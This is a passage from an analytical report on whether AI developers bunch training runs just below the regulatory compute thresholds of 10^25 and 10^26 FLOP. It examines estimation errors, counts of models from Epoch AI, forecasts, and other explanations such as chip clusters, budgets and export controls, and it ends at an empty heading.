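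Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is more optimistic, saying that researchers can estimate compute even when a developer doesn't report it. It also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their largest models. Without those numbers, outsiders can't count the operations directly, and a hardware estimate has to rely on leaks or guesses. Usually they can only infer compute from benchmark scores, which Epoch AI avoids doing for reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, yet its largest known run was still for a model from 2025, so larger runs have probably taken place without a public estimate.

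### How the errors blur bunching

Suppose that every developer that avoids a threshold trains at 0.9 of it, and that outside estimates have the accuracy of the "Confident" label. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval of a factor of 3 means a standard deviation of

σ = ln 3 / 1.645 ≈ 0.668

An avoider whose training run used 0.9 of the threshold appears above it if the log error in the estimate is larger than ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, or 0.158 standard deviations. About 44% of avoiders would therefore appear to have crossed the threshold, since 1 − Φ(0.158) ≈ 0.44, where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. Only about 13% would appear between 0.8 and 1.0 of the threshold, where a researcher would look for bunching, since Φ(0.158) − Φ(−0.176) ≈ 0.13.

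The earlier example assumed 20 runs in each factor of ten, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Without avoiders, an average of about 1.9 runs would fall between 0.8 and 1.0 times the threshold. Estimation errors don't change that average, because as many estimates move into the range as out of it. Chance alone would produce five or more models there slightly less than 5% of the time, so five is the smallest count that would be significant at the 5% level. The last column shows how many avoiders would raise the expected count to five.

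| 90% interval | Where it applies | Avoiders that appear above the threshold | Avoiders that appear between 0.8 and 1.0 of it | Avoiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | Roughly the EU's standard for developers | 25% | 52% | 6 |
| Factor of 3 | "Confident" | 44% | 13% | 23 |
| Factor of 5 | Upper end of the error for imputed estimates | 46% | 9% | 34 |
| Factor of 10 | "Likely" | 47% | 6% | 48 |
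| Factor of 31 | "Speculative" | 48% | 4% | 72 |

The first row is there for comparison. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, EU guidelines require developers' own compute estimates to be accurate within 30%. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training popular open models, also assumed 30% uncertainty in its FLOP estimates.

With 23 avoiders and "Confident" estimates, the test would detect the excess only slightly more than half the time. An 80% chance of detection would require about 36 avoiders, or about 75 with "Likely" estimates. But in the same example, full avoidance at the European threshold would involve only about four runs.

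Even these numbers are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the avoiders' models were extra. Without the law, the same developers would have trained slightly larger models, and errors would have put some of the estimates for those models below the threshold anyway. If these larger runs were spread evenly between 1.0 and 1.57 times the threshold, about 11.5% of the estimates would have fallen between 0.8 and 1.0 times the threshold without any avoidance. Avoidance raises that share to 13.3%, a difference of less than two models per hundred avoiders.

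Applied to the four runs in the example, this gives the following counts just below the threshold:

| Accuracy of the estimates | Expected count without avoidance | Expected count with full avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Within a factor of 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With estimates at the "Confident" level, even full avoidance would be almost undetectable. The tiny excess of estimates below the threshold would become significant only with more than 20,000 runs per factor of ten in compute. A test that used the whole distribution, not just the range below the threshold, would do better because avoidance also removes some estimates at higher compute levels. But even if the researcher knew the counterfactual distribution and the size of the errors exactly, the test would need roughly 600 runs per factor of ten for an even chance of detecting full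 avoidance. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected just over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

Drawing many random values from each model's confidence interval and repeating the test would show how much the result depends on errors in the compute estimates. It wouldn't correct those errors, because each draw would add new error to an estimate that already contains some.

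The better option is to use only models whose developers published enough for an accurate calculation. Estimates as close as the two for Llama 2 70B would keep nearly all avoiders on the correct side of the threshold. But the sample would be smaller and less representative. In Costa's data it would consist mostly of models with downloadable weights, so researchers could learn little from it about how the makers of closed models respond to the law. A developer that has trained a model just below a threshold can also influence whether the model enters the sample by choosing what to publish. It has a reason to disclose its total if it wants to prove that the extra duties don't apply, but a reason to withhold it if it left doubtful operations out of the count.

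## What the published estimates show near the thresholds

Nobody appears to have published a test for bunching in AI training compute. The closest published studies forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. The counts below are therefore simple illustrations. They start from Epoch AI's list, from about mid-2025, of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and add later figures.

### Models just above 10^25 FLOP

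Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate. They come from 12 developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for nine of them. Every row of the table except the last covers a range of the same width on a logarithmic scale.

| Training compute (FLOP) | All estimates | Without imputed estimates | Rated high-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.58 × 10^25 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.58 to 2.51 × 10^25 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
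| 2.51 to 3.98 × 10^25 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.98 to 6.31 × 10^25 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6.31 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the simple model, avoidance would empty the range from the threshold to 1.57 times the threshold. The first row covers almost exactly this range, yet it contains six models, about as many as each of the next two rows. Without the estimates that Epoch AI imputed from benchmark scores, the first row has more models than any other, which on its face suggests a cluster just above the threshold rather than the gap that avoidance would produce.

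The six models are less informative than they look, because most of them are too old to show a reaction to the law.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimate (FLOP) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Reported by the developer |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Stated cost |
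| Metabrain | Aramco | March 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | March 2024 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with two other models |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |

The EU's institutions reached their political agreement on the AI Act in early December 2023. By then, Inflection AI had finished training Inflection-2, and Zhipu AI had almost certainly started on GLM-4, which it released less than six weeks later. The next three models came out within about 90 days of the agreement. Developers seldom say when training began, but Epoch AI assumes that the largest recent runs typically last 100 days. At that length, all three runs would have started before the agreement. But smaller runs can be quicker. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so training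 could have started later.

Pangu Ultra is the only one of the six that was clearly planned after the threshold became public. Huawei trained the 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, which gives 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. Using about 7% fewer tokens would have kept it below the threshold, but a Chinese company may have had little reason to care about a European rule.

### Before and after the European agreement

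If developers began to avoid the threshold after the agreement, models just above it should have become rarer. The next table divides the 25 models into those announced by the end of March 2024 and those announced later, on the assumption that training for the first group had probably begun before the agreement.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Announced by March 2024 | Announced later |
|---|---|---|
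| 1.00 to 1.58 × 10^25 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.58 to 2.51 × 10^25 | 4 | 3 |
| Above 2.51 × 10^25 | 1 | 11 |

Five of the 10 earlier models were just above the threshold, compared with one of the 15 later ones. If the date made no difference, at least five of these six models would fall in the earlier group only about 2% of the time. From this comparison alone, a researcher might conclude that the AI Act had made models just above 10^25 FLOP less common.

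Growth in compute explains the pattern at least as well. The median estimate rose from 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier group to 3.6 × 10^25 in the later one, and as runs get bigger, fewer of them land just above any fixed level. A drop about as striking as the one at the real threshold also appears at a placebo threshold of 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP, which no law mentions. Among models above that level, the share less than 58% above it fell from four out of five in the earlier group to three out of 14 in the later one.

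The result also depends on the choice of date. The effect disappears if the dividing line moves by less than four months, to the date of the agreement itself. Only four of the 25 models came out before then (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra). One of those four (25%) was just above the threshold, compared with five of the 21 that followed (24%).

The list contains no models from after 2 August 2025, when the European duties began to apply, so it can't be used to compare models from before and after that date.

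### Models just below 10^25 FLOP

Models below the threshold are harder to count because Epoch AI set out to list the ones above it. The table includes a few smaller models that Epoch AI used as points of comparison in its search, along with some others. The figure for Claude 2 comes from *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of regulating AI models by their size. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 come from applying the formula C ≈ 6ND to numbers the developers published.

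| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimate (FLOP) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Secondhand estimate |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Movie Gen | Meta | October 2024 | "Slightly under" 10^25 | Reported |
| Yi-Lightning | 01.AI | October 2024 | "Just under" 10^25 | Not stated |
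| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |

No model with a precise figure is close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The nearest, Qwen2.5 72B, is 21% below it, and the three well-documented Chinese models from December 2024 onwards used less than half the threshold amount. A developer that wanted the largest possible model without the extra duties would have used much more compute. Compute after pretraining probably doesn't change this for the older models. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total when lawmakers wrote the early compute rules. If it was 90% for Qwen2.5 72B, the total would be about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still 12% below the threshold.

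Four models in the table (Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Movie Gen and Yi-Lightning) are just below the threshold, between 6.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The equally wide range just above it contains six. But there are also the 22 models that Epoch AI could not confidently place below 10^25 FLOP. For some, the range of uncertainty includes the threshold. For others, such as the video generators Kling and Seedance, Epoch AI had too little information for an estimate and relied on the quality of the results and the developer's resources.

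Those 22 models make the comparison nearly meaningless. If none of them is just below the threshold, the count is four below and six above, which shows no sign of bunching, but if all of them are, it could be 26 below and six above, which would look like overwhelming evidence of bunching. Inflection-2.5 could also move below the threshold, since its developer's comparison with GPT-4 implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

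The counts at the European threshold therefore can't show whether developers avoid it. They are evidence against complete avoidance, where nobody trains a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP, though for the period after the agreement that evidence is mainly Pangu Ultra. Even six models just above the threshold would be compatible with some avoidance, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the law.

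### Models near 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's list has no estimate between 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, for GPT-4.5, and 1.5 × 10^26, for Claude Opus 4. The only other model above the American threshold of 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. If developers were avoiding the threshold, there would be a gap above it and a cluster of models just below it. The list has a gap above the threshold, but no model within 35% below it.

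The gap may not even exist, because two of the three models around it could be on either side. Epoch AI rates its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure for GPT-4.5 is an imputed estimate, and a later analysis points to a much larger run. To estimate what OpenAI spent on the model, Epoch AI used satellite images and other evidence about the data centre. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and the training time at 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the low and high ends give:

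40,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

100,000 × 165 × 86,400 seconds × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Both results are above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the listed figure of 6.4 × 10^25 requires assuming the smallest cluster, the shortest run and a utilisation of only about 20%. GPT-4.5 therefore probably crossed the threshold, which would put it above the gap rather than at its lower edge, where it seemed to be.

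President Biden announced the 10^26 line in an executive order in October 2023, and Heim and Koessler noted that there was still no official report of a model above it as of July 2024. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI began training GPT-4.5 in May, presumably of 2024, and xAI announced Grok-3 in February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked the order. Both companies probably did most of this training while the order applied. Grok-3 shows that xAI was willing to exceed the line by a wide margin, but it is weak evidence of what a developer would do if its preferred run were only slightly above the line, or of how developers would respond to California's law, which brought heavier duties and took effect almost a year later.

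Later models add little evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but xAI released it in July 2025, after the executive order was revoked and before California passed SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the European duties began. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would therefore be below 10^26 FLOP if the older estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, but could be above or below it if the estimate from the data centre is right.

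There are almost no public compute estimates for 2026. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable models with their own training run had one. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that by December 2026, half of the notable models on Our World in Data's chart had no estimate. These included almost every leading model of the past year, and no developer of a leading model on the article's timeline had reported a compute figure.

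Anthropic has said that most of its Claude models from 2026 stayed within 10^26 FLOP, without giving a figure for each. In a forum discussion of that statement, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. Such guesses can place models above or below the threshold, but a bunching test also requires each model's distance from it.

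No model with a numerical estimate in this count began training after January 2026, when California's duties took effect. These estimates therefore cannot be used to compare training runs before and after the current law at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### How many models a test might have by 2028 and 2030

More models will cross both thresholds in the next few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) extrapolates from past growth to the end of 2028. Epoch AI made a similar forecast to 2030, with one scenario that continues current trends and two that represent plausible extremes. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they are already building. In the aggressive one, investors spend heavily because they expect AI to automate much of the economy.

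| Forecast | By | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, current trends | 2028 | Not given | About 80 |
| Epoch AI, current trends | 2030 | Not given | 235 |
| Epoch AI, conservative | 2030 | Not given | 61 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | 2030 | Not given | 528 |

These totals are cumulative, and most of the models will be too large to matter for a bunching test. Based on Kumar and Manning's median estimates, about 84 models would fall between the two thresholds by the end of 2028. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 16 would be between 1.0 and 1.57 times the European threshold, where developers have a reason to shrink a run.

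With exact compute figures, 84 models could be enough to detect avoidance. If models were equally dense below the threshold, about eight would normally fall between 0.8 and 1.0 times 10^25 FLOP, and a count of 14 would be significant at the 5% level. Full avoidance would raise the expected count to about 24. If developers responded only as often as companies did at the three US disclosure thresholds, where 22% to 52% reacted, the expected count would be 12 to 17, and the test would detect the avoidance between 30% and 80% of the time.

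With outside estimates at Epoch AI's "Confident" level, even a test on the whole distribution would need roughly 600 models per factor of ten in training compute. By 2028 there would be only about a seventh of that number, so better measurements would help far more than waiting for more models.

Epoch AI's main scenario projects 235 models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2030, more than 100 of them above 10^27. That leaves at most 135 between 10^26 and 10^27, of which about 11 would be close enough to the threshold for the simple model to predict that their developers would avoid crossing it.

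The number of models recorded near 10^25 FLOP may grow more slowly than these forecasts imply, because databases cover ordinary models less well than leading ones. According to Epoch AI's forecast, for example, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 156 of them counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. As leading models use more compute, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP will attract less attention, and fewer people will estimate its compute.

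### Using the forecast as a counterfactual

Epoch AI's method could also help estimate the counterfactual distribution, the hardest part of a bunching study. To forecast model counts, Epoch AI measures each run's size relative to the largest run of its time. It fitted a trend to the compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, collected the distances between the models and the trend, and shifted them so that the largest run equals 1. The resulting distribution has a few models near the top and many far below.

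A researcher could apply it to a legal threshold as follows:

1. For each year, divide the threshold by the compute of the largest run. The European threshold was about half of the largest known run when GPT-4 came out, and is now a fiftieth.
2. Use the historical distribution to find what share of runs normally falls just below and just above that fraction.
3. Multiply the shares by the number of models that year, and add up the years.
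4. Compare the totals with the models actually counted on each side.

This would account for the growth that spoiled the comparison around March 2024, because the expected counts would fall as the frontier moved away from the threshold. It would also help separate the law's effect from developers' habits. If companies tend to train a second model at a tenth of the size of their largest, those models form a cluster that moves up every year, while a legal threshold stays fixed.

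Epoch AI warns that its forecast doesn't account for regulation changing the number of models above a threshold. This is a weakness in a forecast, but a counterfactual should exclude the law's effects. The underlying data aren't entirely free of the law's influence, since they include 2024, the year after the European agreement. A careful researcher would use only data through 2023, although this would exclude one of the years with the most large models.

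The distribution is also too uncertain to reveal a small gap. Epoch AI found no clear trend in its shape, but the shape varies a lot from year to year, and using 2010 instead of 2017 can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. Suppose the method predicted four models just above the threshold, give or take a factor of two. If the true expectation were two, the range would be empty 14% of the time by chance, so even if developers avoided it completely, the result might be hard to distinguish from chance. The upper end of the distribution is even less certain. For 2030, Epoch AI's three scenarios include 3, 11 and 56 models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

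A researcher could easily mistake a lack of published estimates for evidence that developers are keeping training runs below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's main scenario had about 10 models above that threshold by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Of the models with a numerical estimate, at most four exceeded it: Grok-3, Grok 4, probably GPT-4.5 and possibly Claude Opus 4. That is far fewer than in the main scenario, though the conservative scenario had only about 10 such models by 2027. Most of the companies that could afford a run of that size no longer publish enough for an estimate, so a low count could mean either that developers trained few such models or that nobody can estimate the compute of the ones they did train.

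## Other reasons why training runs cluster

A clear cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would not prove that the law caused it. Developers plan a run around the chips, money and time they have. These often come in standard amounts, so developers can end up with runs of similar size even if they have never heard of the thresholds.

### The arithmetic of a run

Developers can plan a run with the same calculation that outsiders use to estimate one from its hardware:

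compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

At 40% utilisation and the peak speed that Epoch AI gives for 16-bit numbers, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs this many operations in an hour:

(9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP

Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 18 days on 16,000 chips. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

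An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and the thresholds don't adjust for precision. So a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic could reach 10^25 FLOP in half the time with the same chips. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the 8-bit speed to estimate that a run at the scale of 2026, with 200,000 H100s working for three months at 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 13 times the American threshold.

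Chip-hours can be converted to dollars using the rental price of an H100, which was $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column of the table applies the simple model of avoidance to the resulting costs, again using The Future Society's estimates of compliance costs.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Arithmetic | Chip-hours | Cost of the run | Runs that shrink |
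|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 16-bit | 7.0 million | $21 million | Up to 1.32 times the threshold |
| 10^25 | 8-bit | 3.5 million | $10 million | Up to 1.47 times |
| 10^26 | 16-bit | 70 million | $207 million | Up to 1.12 times |
| 10^26 | 8-bit | 35 million | $104 million | Up to 1.17 times |

The limits were 1.57 and 1.21 with Heim and Koessler's older cost figures. Computing time now costs more than they assumed, so a fixed compliance cost matters less and the law should keep even fewer runs below the thresholds.

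The best-known dollar figures are older still. In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a training run would cost about $10 million at 10^25 FLOP and $104 million at 10^26. He assumed 8-bit arithmetic and $2 per chip-hour, then added 50% for bugs and cluster failures. At the November 2026 price per chip-hour, with his other assumptions unchanged, the estimates would be about $15 million and $154 million.

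### Cluster sizes and the length of a run

Developers don't choose the length of a run freely. Epoch AI treats 100 days as typical of the largest recent runs, such as those for GPT-4 and Grok-3. In its median projection, run length at first grows by about 13% a year. In its low projection, runs stay at 100 days because competition pushes companies to release better models often. It caps run length at about nine months, assuming that developers time their runs to get the most performance per dollar.

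If runs all last about the same time, the compute they use depends mostly on the number of chips. Companies often build clusters in powers of two or in round thousands. The table shows how much compute an H100 cluster would produce in 100 days of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation.

| H100 chips | Compute after 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| 4,096 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 16,384 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
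| 24,576 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 32,768 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 |

Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100 GPUs each in March 2024. A 100-day training run on one of them would use 16% less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If several companies had built GPU clusters of that size, their runs could have bunched just below the threshold and looked like avoidance, even if no company had tried to stay under it.

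Such a cluster would probably be spread out, because utilisation varies widely. Epoch AI allows for 20% to 60% based on past runs, and over that range the same 24,576 chips would perform between 4.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster would also move when companies bought faster chips, while the legal threshold would stay fixed.

### Round budgets

A manager is more likely to approve $20 million for a training run than $21.3 million. At the late November price, $20 million buys 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of 16-bit training, 3% below the European threshold, and $200 million buys 9.7 × 10^25, 3% below the American one. Compute totals alone would not distinguish developers with those budgets from developers avoiding the law.

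The coincidence doesn't last, because rental prices change quickly. The rental price of an H100 rose by 22% in the month to early September 2026, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Measures of the price also disagree. In mid-October, the average transaction price was much lower than the median advertised rate, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

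| Price | Dollars per chip-hour | Run that $20 million buys (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2026 | 2.69 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Early September 2026 | 3.28 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Mid-October, transactions | 2.74 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Mid-October, advertised | 3.53 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Late November 2026 | 2.95 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

As chip rental prices change, the amount of compute that a fixed budget buys can cross the threshold and cross back within weeks. Round budgets can therefore explain a cluster among a few runs that developers priced at about the same time, but they are unlikely to explain one that stays at the same level of compute for years. Large developers also tend to own their chips or rent them on long contracts, so their costs follow rental prices only loosely.

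### Chip shortages in China

American export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to buy the best chips, and this alone can keep their runs below 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, using roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At that pace, the same chips would have needed more than five months to reach the European threshold, well over the 100 days that Epoch AI considers typical.

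A developer short of chips can train for longer or wait for more chips instead of making the run smaller. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.5 might be delayed until 2027 because of American limits on computing, and that the time between Moonshot AI's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Either response leaves fewer Chinese models above the threshold for a while. A researcher who pools them with American and European models could mistake the effect of export controls for an effect of the AI Act.

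### Popular model sizes

Many developers have released models with about 70 billion parameters. This size is convenient because the model takes up about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form and fits on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Developers also like to match the size of a rival's model, which makes comparisons easier.

By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes

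6 × (7.0 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

and training a 72-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion takes

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

These are the numbers for Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Epoch AI's figure for Qwen2.5 72B is slightly higher because it uses the exact parameter count. These are two of the four models counted earlier between 6.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the legal threshold isn't needed to explain the compute used for either. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. If developers keep models this size and train them on more data, this cluster will gradually move above the threshold.

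One training project can also produce several models. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases three versions, with post-training that adds 2%, 5% and 10%. All three would fall between 9.1 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Counting them separately would produce a cluster of three, although the developer made only one decision about size. Epoch AI avoids this in its forecast by counting DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, as a single model.

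### The frontier effect

When the largest training runs have only just reached a certain level of compute, many models fall below that level and almost none above it, with or without a legal threshold there. This frontier effect looks much like avoidance, and it is likely to appear at legal thresholds because legislators set them near the size of the largest current runs.

Epoch AI found that since 2010 a median of three notable models a year used more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. If the largest run were exactly at a new threshold, a typical year would have about three models within a factor of ten below it and none above. Suppose that ten models a year fall in each factor of ten below the largest run, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table compares the ranges just below and just above the threshold, each a factor of 1.58 wide.

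| Largest run | Models just below the threshold | Models just above it |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 2 | 0 |
| 1.26 times the threshold | 2 | 1 |
| 1.58 times the threshold or more | 2 | 2 |

The imbalance disappears once the largest run is far enough above the threshold. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's main scenario, 4.6 times a year, that takes less than four months. But companies reach the threshold at different times. OpenAI passed 10^25 FLOP with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Mistral AI reached about 1.1 × 10^25 with Mistral Large eleven months later. In data that combine many companies, the imbalance can last for years as smaller developers approach the threshold one after another.

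The frontier effect matters most at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that Grok-3 was the first model above that level, so few larger models would be expected in 2025 even without a law. At 10^25, the effect has probably faded for the leading companies but not for newcomers, which also have the most to gain from staying below a threshold. The frontier effect and deliberate avoidance of the threshold therefore predict the same pattern among newcomers.

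A researcher can check how scarce models normally are just above a newly reached compute level by looking at levels that the largest runs passed before any of these laws existed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counts the models above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP for each year from 2020 to 2023. If models were as scarce just above 10^24 FLOP when the largest runs first reached it as they later were just above 10^26, the laws would not be needed to explain the later scarcity.

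### Better algorithms and reinforcement learning

Developers are now more likely to stop short of a threshold by accident, because using more compute is no longer the obvious way to build a better model. Anthropic says it trained Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Some of these advanced the frontier of capabilities, and some used considerably less compute than that. backslashN notes that the totals include post-training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credited many recent gains to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

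A lack of money or chips doesn't explain runs of that size. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That would pay for more than 40 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $207 million each. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If OpenAI used all of them for a single run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in under two days. Both companies need most of their chips for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, but a small share would be enough for a run of that size.

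There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic, a rich company, mostly stays below 10^26 FLOP to avoid the threshold. A developer that wanted to escape the law would stop just short of the threshold, not considerably below it. Since June, Anthropic has also proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Avoidance is still possible for a particular model, because Anthropic did not give a figure for each one.

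It is less clear why better algorithms should make runs smaller. Suppose a new algorithm makes every operation worth three. In the simple model, the developer's profit changes from a ln C − pC to

a ln(3C) − pC = a ln 3 + a ln C − pC

The extra term, a ln 3, doesn't depend on C, so the best run is the same size as before and the developer gets a better model. Runs shrink only if something else changes. The developer may want only a certain level of ability, in which case it needs a third of the compute. A planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would then shrink to 10^26, the American threshold. Or chips may become more valuable for other uses, which in effect raises p, the price of compute. If an hour of chip time becomes twice as valuable for experiments or reinforcement learning, the best pretraining run is half as large.

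Reinforcement learning has probably had that effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training for o1-high, OpenAI's o1 model at its high reasoning setting, probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and concluded that compute used this way improved a model far more than the same amount of extra pretraining would have.

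Reinforcement learning can push a model over a threshold. Epoch AI found that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If reinforcement learning grew from 10% of pretraining compute to 100%, the total for a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would rise from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Growth that fast can't continue for long, since reinforcement learning would soon take up most of a developer's training compute.

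Pretraining has become more productive too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss curve doesn't show how much of the change came from larger runs and how much from better methods. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so outsiders can't use it to work out a model's total training compute.

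Vladimir Nesov's guesses about Claude show how far this can mislead a well-informed outsider. He first guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, then lowered the figure to about 25,000 after McCandlish's statement. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s would produce about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit training in 100 days. That total fits the statement and is 14% below the 10^26 FLOP threshold for reasons unrelated to the law.

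### Comparing runs before and after an announcement

To compare runs from before and after developers learned of a threshold, a researcher needs each model's training compute and the date when its developer fixed the size of the run. Developers usually publish only release dates, which are a poor substitute. A developer can also cut short a run that it planned before learning of the threshold, so even a reliable start date doesn't show which group a model belongs in.

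The larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time as the laws. Epoch AI assumes that models trained on H100s began to appear around July 2023, five months before the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act. The new chips changed how much compute a typical cluster could deliver in 100 days. In California, Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, while developers were moving compute into reinforcement learning. Anyone comparing only dates would attribute the effects of both changes to the laws. Correcting for growth in the largest runs helps account for the frontier effect, but not for new chips or training methods.

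### Placebo thresholds

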